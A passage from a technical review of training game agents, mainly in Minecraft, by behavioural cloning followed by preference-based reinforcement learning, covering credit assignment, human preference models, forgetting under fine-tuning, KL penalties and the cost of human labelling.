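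### One verdict for thousands of actions

Working out which actions earned a verdict is called credit assignment. If the only feedback is a score $r$ for the whole episode, the simplest reinforcement learning rule changes the policy's weights in the direction

$$\hat g = r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the change that would make one of the agent's actions more likely, and the same $r$ multiplies all of them. If a judge likes the finished house, training reinforces all 14,400 actions, including any the agent took while stuck in a ditch. Useless actions turn up about equally often with good and bad scores, so their effects eventually cancel out, but the number of episodes this takes is a problem.

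A toy example shows roughly how many episodes are needed. At every step, the policy presses a key with probability one half, and a single weight sets the log-odds of pressing it. Only one of the 14,400 steps affects the score, which is 1 if the agent presses the key at that step and 0 if it doesn't. Training subtracts the average score from $r$, a standard way to reduce noise. The useful part of each episode's gradient estimate is then 0.25, while the other steps add noise with a standard deviation of 30. Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so it takes about 14,400 episodes, or 2,880 hours of play, to reduce the noise to 0.25. With 1,680 steps, the average length of a human waterfall attempt, it takes about 1,680 episodes.

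*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same argument more generally. The sum has $T$ uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows nearly in proportion to $T$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives a bound on the noise that also grows in proportion to the horizon when the score stays between 0 and 1, though the true growth can differ. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that the noise also depends on how the terms are correlated and on what training subtracts from the score, so no rule based on the horizon alone holds in every case.

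Discounting reduces the noise by giving actions little credit for distant results. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward ten minutes away counts for about six millionths of its value. The agent's choice of building site would get almost no credit for the finished house.

A reward model can help because it scores every step. But if it was trained on comparisons of whole episodes, it had to learn from those comparisons which steps mattered. A difference of 1 in total score between two attempts at building the house averages only 0.00007 per step, compared with 0.04 for clips of 25 steps.

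Judging an episode in parts can help a great deal, depending on the kind of answer people give. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divided episodes of $H$ steps into $m$ equal parts. If the judge reports the total reward of each part as a number, using more parts hardly speeds up learning. If the judge gives only a thumbs up or down, the bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor

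$$e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a single step can bring. If $Hr_{\max}$ is 20, this factor is about 22,000 with one rating per episode and 2.7 with ten. Du and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind in the worst case.

The chance of a thumbs up follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. Raising a total reward from 0 to 1 raises that chance from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 10 to 11 only raises the chance from 99.995% to 99.998%, so the improvement barely affects the rating. Comparisons suffer less because they depend on the gap between two episodes' totals, which can be small even when both totals are large. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about ratings and sums in a more general setting.

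### Do people add up rewards?

The usual Bradley–Terry formula for comparing clips assumes that people prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this sum the partial return and object that it leaves out how good the agent's situation was at the start and end of the clip.

They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most total reward that a perfect player could still expect from situation $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

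$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the partial return. The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry curve but replaces the difference in partial return with the difference in regret, so that people tend to prefer the clip with less of it.

The two models differ even in a simple case. An agent is ten steps from a cave and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it gets there. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the cave, and another shows it taking two steps away.

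| | Partial return | Best possible total at start | Best possible total at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the cave | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the cave | −2 | −10 | −12 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the agent walking towards the cave. Knox and colleagues give another example in which one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash, because only the other car has lost any reward so far.

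To test the models on people, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The difference is real, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

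The difference between the regret and partial-return models mattered most when there were few labels. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but both models always did with about 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the pairs purely to help the partial-return model; without those pairs, it did worse than random driving.

The regret model would be hard to use in Minecraft because it needs an estimate of $V^*$, which is manageable on a small grid but not for a village house. It also assumes that people recognise the best play. Assmus and colleagues suggest that people instead judge how well the agent they are watching will probably play from then on, which requires less expertise, but did not test this on human judges.

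*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many projects fit the partial-return model to real human preferences. If people actually judge by regret, the reward model learns how far each action falls short of the best one. This could still produce good play because the best action would always score highest. But the partial-return model does not determine the zero point of the reward, which matters when an agent can choose when to stop.

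Suppose the learned reward is 0.001 too high at every step of the waterfall task. An agent that had finished after 1,680 steps could gain another 4.32 in reward by waiting for the time limit instead of pressing Escape. Subtracting a constant from the reward at each step would encourage it to quit early. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in grid worlds where episodes could end early, unless they added a workaround. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes, but in BASALT choosing when to press Escape is part of the task.

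### Goals that depend on what happened earlier

The instructions for the house task allow players to break blocks they misplaced but forbid them to damage existing houses. In both cases, the screen may show a pickaxe breaking the same kind of block, but the right score depends on who placed the block, perhaps several minutes earlier. A reward model that takes only one frame as input has to give both cases the same score.

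Such a model could subtract points at the moment of an obvious harm, such as an attack on a villager. But it could not make the reward for a finished house depend on whether the agent had harmed the village, because the final view may look the same either way. Christiano and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a reward model with memory could handle cases like this, but their Atari model took only the last four frames as input.

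Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built reward models with memory. Their models keep a summary $h$ of the episode so far, and use it to score each step:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{total score} = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The network learns both the scoring rule $R$ and the rule $\delta$ for updating the summary. In one task, treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key, and the model receives the agent's position but no record of the key. The mean squared error in predicting an episode's total reward was 7.8 for a model without memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 for three designs with memory.

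The agent needs the memory as well. Even agents trained on the true reward did badly when they had no record of the past, so Early and colleagues gave the agent the reward model's summary as an extra input. The design also mattered, since only one of the three reliably taught the agent to hover in a landing game where the craft had to take off again and hover.

These experiments used small simulated tasks without images, and a program scored each whole episode with a number. Human comparisons of short clips would be much harder to learn from. A two-second clip of a block breaking does not include the moment when someone placed it, so even a reward model with memory would need much longer recordings, and people can compare fewer of those per hour. The policy may also remember too little. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that VPT agents fine-tuned to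 make waterfalls, pens and houses saw too short a stretch of the past to carry out long plans.

### Asking for more detail, and what it costs

One compromise is to let people watch a long recording but respond to particular moments in it, as DeepMind researchers did by having people mark progress and setbacks. The responses show roughly where the good and bad behaviour is. But the viewer has to pay attention throughout, and may not apply the same standard from beginning to end.

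In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied running scores that 50 people gave while watching agents learn three games for five or ten minutes each. Similar-looking snippets of play often received very different scores. Ji and Chen think people rewarded exploration early on and later expected results. Another possible reason is that each snippet contained only three images, so two that looked alike could deserve different scores because of what had happened before them.

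One method compares scores only within five-second windows. Ten scores in a window give 45 comparisons, and the method treats small differences as ties. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons led to better agents than models trained to predict the raw scores. However, comparisons within five seconds don't show whether the agent did better in the first minute or the tenth.

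Splitting the task into subtasks shortens the horizon. If the house task had four equal stages, each judged separately, then by the toy calculation above each stage would need about 3,600 attempts, and each attempt would be a quarter as long. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) describes an approach broadly like this for BASALT. A designer has to know the stages in advance, and the agent has to recognise when one ends. One team in 2022 had its agent start climbing down from the waterfall when the bucket was emptied, and the winners labelled over 25,000 images to train detectors for caves, animals and building sites. Judging stages separately can also miss faults that span several of them, such as a neat wall made of planks from a neighbour's house.

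Comparing whole episodes removes much of the doubt about how people judge. If two episodes start from the same situation and actions have predictable results, the regret and partial-return models make identical predictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole episodes partly to avoid relying on a wrong model of human preference. Their method corrects a hand-written reward, so using it on a BASALT task would first require someone to write a reward good enough to be worth correcting.

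## How can the second stage of training undo or miss what the first stage taught?

The second stage can erase a skill that the clone learned from people when the agent does not yet get far enough into the game to use it. It can also leave a skill undeveloped when the clone shows it too rarely to earn a reward. Both problems arise because the recordings cover the whole game, while the second stage trains only on what the agent currently does.

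### Skills that fade before they can earn a reward

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a game into "close" situations, which the agent reaches from the start of training, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after it has mastered the close ones. Because one network handles both, each update from a close situation changes weights that the far situations also depend on, and training does not repair the damage until the agent reaches those far situations.

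A toy example shows how large the damage can be. Suppose a Minecraft policy should attack trees early in the game but not attack when it later stands at a furnace. The two situations share features, so each rise of 1 in the log-odds of attacking a tree also raises the log-odds of attacking at the furnace by 0.8. After cloning, the policy acts correctly at the furnace 90% of the time. If reinforcement learning then raises the log-odds of attacking trees by 5, that figure falls to 14%. The reward does not fall, because the agent has not yet reached a furnace. When the agent does reach one, it has to rediscover the skill largely by chance.

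Supervised learning mostly avoids this because its training data mixes early and late situations throughout. In reinforcement learning, the situations a policy trains on depend on how well it plays. Even a clone that plays slightly worse than its demonstrator may seldom reach the late game, because its small errors compound.

Wołczyk and colleagues found that the second stage can undo what the first taught in NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons. They started from the best neural-network policy for the game at the time, a clone trained on 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules. The clone scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score made it worse, and it never recovered. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour, the score rose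 to over 10,000.

A high score in NetHack does not always mean good play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of making progress. The improved agent discussed here also did well on measures other than score, including the number of levels it visited.

The researchers ran two further experiments in which the starting policy knew only the later part of a task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the policy had trained from the seventh room onwards and then had to play from the first. In the other experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and then push an object around a wall. The policy knew only the last two steps.

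| Task | Starting policy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Scores about 5,000 | Gets worse and does not recover | Scores over 10,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Can play from Room 7 onwards | Loses much of its skill in Room 7 and regains only part of it | Keeps the skill and gets a higher score |
| Four-step robot task | Can do the last two steps | Does no better than training from scratch | Completes all four steps in 80% of attempts |

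After 100,000 training steps, the policy's success at the last step of the robot task had fallen to zero, although it still gave high probability to the right actions in some situations. The policy later relearned the step, but with a different solution, so the original training had helped very little. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the forgetting, which got worse as the unfamiliar first part of the task grew longer.

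### Which situations to protect

Wołczyk and colleagues compared several ways of protecting old skills. Two of them use the same penalty but apply it in different situations:

$$L_{\text{kickstart}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big],\qquad L_{\text{replay}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the starting policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $s$ is a situation. Kickstarting applies the penalty in situations that the current policy reaches, while replay applies it in a stored set $B$ of situations from the first stage of training. Both methods reverse the order of the two policies relative to the KL penalty in the usual preference objective, so the penalty is largest when the new policy stops doing something that the old one often did.

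Kickstarting worked best for the overall score in NetHack, but it did not protect every skill. One example is Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in one branch of the dungeon. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps for the rest of the game. The researchers tested this skill separately by starting agents at the point where AutoAscend had first entered the puzzle. Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the skill, and kickstarting did not preserve it well because the agent did not reach the puzzle early in training. Replay preserved it because the stored situations included the puzzle from the start of training.

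In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, kickstarting failed completely. The starting policy had not been trained on the early part of either task, so the penalty made the agent keep to behaviour that made no sense there. Replay let the agent learn the early part while preserving its skill on the later part.

This is encouraging for the hybrid because human recordings normally include the end of the task, so they can supply the situations for replay. Ibarz and colleagues did something similar when they kept training their Atari agents on demonstrations alongside the learned reward. In the Minecraft house task, replay could keep the agent from forgetting the final slow turn to show the walls while it was still learning to choose a site. Replay would also preserve bad habits in the recordings, such as standing in front of a finished waterfall without ending the episode.

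None of these experiments used human preferences, but the forgetting does not depend on where the reward comes from. Preferences could make it harder to notice. If the agent no longer reaches the late game, the clips people compare will not include it, so neither the annotators nor the reward model can detect that the agent has lost a late-game skill.

### The diamond pickaxe

In the largest test in Minecraft, Baker and colleagues trained their VPT clone further with reinforcement learning. The agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. It first had to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, build a furnace, smelt iron and find diamonds. A hand-written reward gave points for each item along the way, so these experiments had no reward model that could be wrong.

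Each version trained for up to about 1.4 million episodes. The researchers ran each version only once because of the cost.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Found a few sticks and never learned to collect logs reliably |
| General clone of 70,000 hours of video | Yes | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but did not learn to smelt iron |
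| General clone, further trained on early-game videos | Yes | Made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same early-game clone | No | Learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People who attempted the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent matched or beat these rates at every step except making the diamond pickaxe.

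Without the KL penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. The agent obtained only the four items that the early-game clone could already obtain before reinforcement learning. Together they are worth at most 4 points, while the agent with the penalty reached about 25. Baker and colleagues think that training on wood-chopping and plank-making erased skills needed later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before the agent had earned any reward for them.

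The run without the penalty also used a learning rate less than a sixth as high, so the comparison does not fully isolate the penalty's effect. That rate was the best of the five the researchers tried. At the standard rate, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect that the penalty also prevented harmful updates early in training, when the value function was still untrained.

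The value function is the part of the network that predicts future reward, and the training algorithm uses its predictions to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. Behavioural cloning does not train the value function, so reinforcement learning begins with a competent policy but useless reward predictions. The researchers set the value function's initial weights to zero because random weights could cause damaging updates. A preference stage that uses this kind of algorithm has the same problem, even if its reward model is accurate.

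### Why the early-game clone got further

The general clone and the early-game clone both had the penalty, but only the early-game clone learned to smelt iron, so forgetting is probably not the main reason the general clone failed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the general clone was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the ore, fuel and furnace. If it never smelted any, it could not be rewarded for doing so.

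The extra cloning added no visible new skills, but it concentrated the policy on the early part of the game, when players work their way up to iron tools. This may have made smelting likely enough for reinforcement learning to find.

A clone's current performance can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will learn. The house-building clone played far better than the early-game clone, and in a preliminary comparison, reinforcement learning from it also went better at first. After 800,000 episodes, however, the early-game clone was ahead and was showing signs of smelting iron. The house builders had worked mainly with wood, sand and dirt, so copying them may have made the clone less likely to use a furnace, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

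The reward can also lead the agent away from the next skill. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn points for stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs one to make a stone pickaxe, so learning to get stone quickly makes the next item harder to discover. If people prefer clips that show fast progress, their feedback could have the same effect.

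### How rare behaviour slows learning

A simple case shows why the clone's starting probabilities matter so much. Suppose the policy makes one choice, picks the good option with probability $p$, and gets a reward of 1 if it does. One weight $\theta$ sets the log-odds of picking that option. If reinforcement learning follows the average reward uphill at a constant learning rate, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

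The agent can learn from the good option only after picking it, so progress is very slow when the probability $p$ of picking it is small. Raising $p$ from 0.6% to 50% takes about 49 times as long as raising it from 30% to 50%. If $p$ is zero, the policy never improves.

One example comes from the Bleeding Edge experiments, in which Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that would always go to one chosen launch pad out of three. They first trained an agent to clone general play, and it favoured the middle pad. They then trained it on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, all with the character that the agent would play. After this, the agent reached one of the three pads in 89% of attempts and spread its choices more evenly.

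Both stages of cloning contributed. An agent of the same size trained only on the 300 runs failed in about 20% of attempts, roughly twice as often as the agent that had first cloned general play. When the agent trained only on the runs missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it kept running into the wall. The two-stage agent sometimes turned round and went back to the pad. None of the 300 runs showed anyone doing this, so the recovery skill had survived the second round of cloning.

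For the preference stage, the researchers recorded 2,400 runs by this agent and used 1,000 of them for training. A program ranked runs to the chosen pad first, runs to another pad second and failed runs last, favouring shorter runs within each group. The reward model used the agent's trained network to process the images. With about 100 comparisons, it predicted more than 90% of the choices in the runs held back for testing. The researchers estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in less than an hour.

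The agent then played 9,600 episodes, or about a day of game time. The reward model gave each episode a single score, and training made every action in the episode more or less likely based on that score. This is a crude way to assign credit, but manageable when an episode lasts no more than 100 steps.

### Left worked and right did not

The agent learned to go to the left pad consistently with every reward model, including the one trained on only 100 comparisons. When the researchers made the right pad the target instead, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. The two tasks look equally difficult, and the program ranked runs by the same rule in both.

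The difference lay in where the successful runs started. Players appear at one of four points, two on each side of the island. Before the preference stage, the agent's successful runs to the left pad started fairly evenly from all four points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad started from the two right-hand points. Half of all episodes start at those two points, and in those episodes the agent almost never earned a high reward.

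If about 30% of all runs reached the right pad, then only about 3 runs in 1,000 both started on the right and ended there. Jelley and colleagues updated the policy after every 16 runs, so at first training would have included one such run about every 21 updates, and it lasted only 600 updates. An agent that learned to go right from the two left-hand starting points but not from the others would succeed about half the time, close to the 40% observed.

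The narrow range of behaviour could also mislead a reward model. The researchers trained some reward models on random summaries of the images, without using the agent's network. For the right pad, these models got worse as the number of comparisons grew, until they agreed with the true ranking only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began at the same starting point, these models may have learned to reward short runs from that point instead of runs to the right pad. The reward models that used the agent's network did not have this problem.

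Part of the problem came from the second round of cloning, on 300 selected runs, which made the agent better at reaching a pad but reduced the variety of routes it took. When the researchers skipped this round and applied the preference stage to the original clone, the agent learned to go left and right more evenly, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate because the original clone was less competent.

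A further round of cloning before reinforcement learning fixed the problem. The reward model scored the 1,000 training runs, and the agent cloned the best 200. After reinforcement learning within the original training budget, the agent reached the right pad in nearly every attempt. The extra cloning also helped the agent learn to go left faster.

Very few of those 200 runs can have started on the right, since the agent had hardly ever gone from there to the right pad. The extra cloning probably made the agent more likely to turn right from anywhere, so it began to succeed from the starting points on the right too. This works when the rare behaviour is similar to something the agent already does often. A Minecraft agent that never smelts iron has no similar successes for the reward model to select.

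The agent went to all three pads before the preference stage, so counting outcomes alone would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it only when they plotted routes by starting point. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to check separately whether agents that start on a slope, beside water or in a village with no flat ground ever produce the behaviour people want.

### How closely to hold the agent to the clone

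The strength of the KL penalty determines how far a preference stage can change such rare behaviour. For a single choice, the policy that gives the best balance between learned reward and the usual penalty is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the clone, $\hat r$ the learned reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two options, and the clone picks the better one 1% of the time. If that option's reward is higher by 1, a $\beta$ of 1 raises its share only to 2.7%, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. The result is the same if the reward model is wrong and the option is really worse. A strong penalty therefore keeps the clone's faults along with its skills, and a weak one allows both improvement and collapse.

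Baker and colleagues ran into both problems in Minecraft. With a strong penalty, the agent could not make full use of the reward, and with a weak one it lost its cloned skills. They started with a fairly strong penalty and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every round of training, which reduced it to roughly a seventh of its original strength over about 4,000 rounds. This schedule protects late-game skills while the agent is learning to reach them and gives it more freedom afterwards.

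The penalty also helped the agent explore. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for random behaviour to keep the agent trying new things when it has no reward to follow. In these runs, the KL penalty replaced that bonus and made the agent behave like the clone when it had no better information. Behaving like the clone was much more likely to be useful than pressing random keys.

A penalty that weakens during training suits a reward that stays correct, such as an item count. With a learned reward, the penalty would be weakest late in training, when the policy has moved furthest from the clips that people first compared, so fresh comparisons would matter more then. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that protecting old behaviour can do harm if the starting policy is poor, and that it may be hard to tell where the policy is worth protecting. A clone of mixed human play will usually be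 good in some situations and poor in others, so a single penalty strength for the whole game is bound to be a compromise.

### Cloning with later training in mind

Another approach is to change the first stage so that the clone keeps more options open. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, point out that a clone trained on few examples can be overconfident. If the only two recordings of a situation both show the player digging, a clone that matches the data exactly will always dig there, even though the players might sometimes have placed a block instead. They proved that in some problems, no amount of later play by such a clone can reveal the missing action.

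Neural networks that choose between key presses give every action at least a small probability, so in Minecraft the missing action would be extremely rare instead of impossible. Adding random actions everywhere would make it more common, but would also disrupt behaviour the clone had learned well.

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. Suppose there are $A$ possible actions, and the recordings contain $n$ visits to a situation, with action $a$ taken in $n_a$ of them. If every way of playing was equally likely before anyone saw the data, the best estimate of the demonstrator's behaviour is

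$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a)=\frac{n_a+1}{n+A}$$

If there are ten possible actions and two visits both show digging, the estimate gives digging a probability of 25% and every other action 8.3%. After 1,000 visits that all show digging, the probability of digging rises to 99.1%. The method mixes a small amount of this estimate into the ordinary clone. The researchers proved that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor, and still tries the actions that the demonstrator might take.

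The guarantee is weaker for long games because the share of $\pi_{\text{post}}$ in the mixture is at most one divided by the horizon, which would be 1/14,400 for the house task. An action that has a probability of 8.3% under the formula would then have a probability of about six in a million.

The practical version, for robots with continuous movements, is less cautious. It trains many networks on different random samples of the recordings and measures how much their predictions differ in each situation. It then trains the final policy on the recorded actions plus random noise, with more noise where the predictions differ more. This needs only supervised learning, so it fits easily into an existing cloning pipeline.

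The table gives average success rates on 16 simulated household tasks. The improvement method first recorded 2,000 attempts by the policy and trained a second network to predict which actions would lead to success. It then sampled several actions from the policy at every step and chose the one the second network rated most likely to succeed.

| Kind of cloning | Before improvement | After improvement |
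|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Same amount of noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| More noise where the data are uncertain | 23.5% | 63.4% |

The three policies started out almost equally good but differed greatly in how much they could improve. On three other simulated tasks, the method's advantage over ordinary cloning was smaller, at 2 to 13 percentage points. The method also helped a real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 tests, compared with 5 of 20 for ordinary cloning.

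The more varied policy helped by giving the second network a good range of actions to choose from, not by collecting better practice data. The ordinary clone offered too few actions. On a simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the attempts and the other to propose the actions in the final test. Success was 83% when the ordinary clone collected the attempts and the more varied policy proposed the actions, but only 29% when the roles were reversed. The more varied policy also improved faster in some experiments where reinforcement learning changed its weights, a method closer to a preference stage.

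All of these tests used a true signal of success on robot tasks, so they do not show how well the method would work with human comparisons in a game. Some of the extra variety would also be harmful in Minecraft. In situations that the recordings barely cover, the added noise could make the agent press Escape, and a single press ends the episode. A version for BASALT would need to exclude such irreversible actions from the noise, even though ending the episode at the right moment is one of the skills that the clone most needs to improve.

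## What does human labelling cost, and how reliable are the labels?

Comparing whole episodes makes people's judgements easier to interpret, but it takes far more of their time than comparing short clips. The hybrid method also needs people to record demonstrations and check the quality of the data, and it needs a running game to generate new behaviour for them to judge. The table gives published figures for recording demonstrations and comparing behaviour.

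| Work | Amount | People's time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for VPT (Minecraft) | General play and set tasks | About 4,500 hours | $90,000 |
| Demonstrations for BASALT (Minecraft) | 13,128 attempts at four tasks | 361 hours | $20 an hour, from a budget of $10,000 |
| Comparisons for BASALT | 3,049 pairs | 273 hours | $14,849 |
| Comparisons for Atari, 2017 | 5,500 pairs per game | About 5 hours per game | About $36 per 5,000 pairs, at the US minimum wage |
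| Comparisons for Atari, 2018 | 6,800 pairs per game | About 9 hours per game | Not reported |

### Recording and comparing

Baker and colleagues paid the VPT contractors $20 an hour. They spent about $160,000 in all, because bugs in the recording software spoiled some of the data and other recordings were for ideas they later dropped. About $40,000 of this paid for the recordings used to train the inverse dynamics model, the network that infers key presses from video. They estimate that $2,000 worth would have given most of the same results. Paying people to record the 70,000 hours of play that VPT took from online videos would have cost $1.4 million at the same wage.

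Atari demonstrations take much less human time. Ibarz and colleagues used between 12 and 84 minutes of expert play per game, and this typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

In BASALT, a demonstration cost less than a comparison, even though judging a long game takes less skill than playing it. Even if the whole $10,000 was spent on the 13,128 attempts, each attempt cost about 76 cents, while each comparison cost $4.87. An average waterfall demonstration also contains about 1,680 actions. The two prices are not quite comparable, because the judges also answered several detailed questions about each pair and wrote at least 100 characters to justify their choice.

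Comparing two short Atari clips cost less than a cent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour and a training run about $25 in computing, so they saw little point in reducing the number of comparisons further. At BASALT's price, the 5,500 comparisons for one Atari game would have cost about $27,000.

### Checking the work

Milani and colleagues hired BASALT's judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They accepted only people with at least 10,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 99%, who then had to pass a quiz on Minecraft. The researchers still had to discard some judges' answers, such as those from people who gave the same answer every time. As a further check, they suggest including an agent that acts at random, which should do badly on every question except which player did the least harm.

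Demonstrations need checking too. Milani and colleagues sorted the recordings by various measures and looked at the extremes. In 67 of the cave recordings, apparently all by one contractor, the player found a cave but kept exploring instead of pressing Escape to end the episode. The researchers estimate that odd recordings make up less than 1% of the data, though they did not watch all of it. These 67 matter disproportionately because they teach a policy not to press Escape inside a cave.

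### Producing new behaviour to judge

In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human annotators, the agent played about 1.2 million steps every six hours, so a full run of 50 million steps takes about ten days. Annotators have to spread the nine hours of labelling over those ten days for the comparisons to keep up with the agent, and they still see less than 1% of what it does.

Minecraft normally runs in real time, but Baker and colleagues built a version that can run faster. Each of their longest training runs had about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 26 years of play. If people had compared, in pairs, one in every thousand episodes from one of these runs, they would have had to judge about 700 pairs and watch about 233 hours of video.

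Many copies of a game can run at once, but each one needs a computer. The 9,600 runs in the Bleeding Edge preference stage took about a day of game time. The same number of full-length attempts at the Minecraft house would take 80 days.

### What ten hours of feedback buys

Suppose a person has ten hours to give feedback and watches every recording in full, at normal speed and one at a time. They can compare 100 pairs of three-minute cave searches, at six minutes per pair, but only 25 pairs of twelve-minute house attempts, at 24 minutes per pair. If they call 44% of those 25 pairs equal, as the BASALT judges did in 2022, they choose a winner in about 14.

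Ties have some value because they train the reward model to give the two recordings similar scores. Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as they were not too common. But 14 clear answers are very few for learning what makes a good house.

In the ten-second Bleeding Edge task, about 100 comparisons produced a reward model that predicted over 90% of the choices in unseen runs. A program supplied these labels without errors, but a person could watch the 100 pairs in 33 minutes. On the house task, a person would have to watch for about 71 hours to get 100 clear answers, assuming the same share of ties. A house is also much harder to judge than a run to a launch pad, so 100 answers would probably not be enough.

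BASALT's judges worked faster than this calculation assumes. They averaged 375 seconds per pair on the house task and 300 seconds on the cave task, although the time limit for the house task is four times as long. At 375 seconds per pair, ten hours would cover 96 pairs of houses and give about 54 clear answers. Some agents may have ended their attempts early, and the videos appeared side by side, so a judge could play both at once. Some judges probably also skipped ahead and could have missed damage to the village.

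Playing the videos at four times normal speed would raise the number of house pairs from 25 to 100. This works for faults that stay on the screen, such as a missing roof. But if the agent takes one second to hit a villager, the judge would have only a quarter of a second to notice.

Shorter clips let a person compare even more pairs. At the Atari rate of 750 an hour, a person could compare 7,500 pairs of two-second clips in ten hours, but would see almost nothing of how each build turned out. A compromise would be to show only the last 30 seconds, when the agent turns to show its house. A person could then compare 600 pairs in the same time and see the finished houses, but not how the agent got its materials.

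### How often are the labels right?

If a task has a known true reward, researchers can check whether people prefer the clip with the higher reward. Bakshi and Bose tested a planner on simulated robots. They used crowd labels for two running robots and did the comparisons for a robot arm themselves.

| Labels | Task | Matched the true ranking | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2,000 pairs | HalfCheetah (running robot) | 73% | 10–15% |
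| Crowd workers, 2,000 pairs | Hopper (hopping robot) | 64% | 10–15% |
| First researcher, 300 pairs | Opening a drawer | 97.6% of decided pairs | 18% |
| Second researcher, 300 pairs | Opening a drawer | 97.7% of decided pairs | 13% |
| One researcher, 300 pairs | Sliding a plate | 97.2% of decided pairs | 17% |

The two researchers also agreed with each other on all 73 pairs that both of them had decided.

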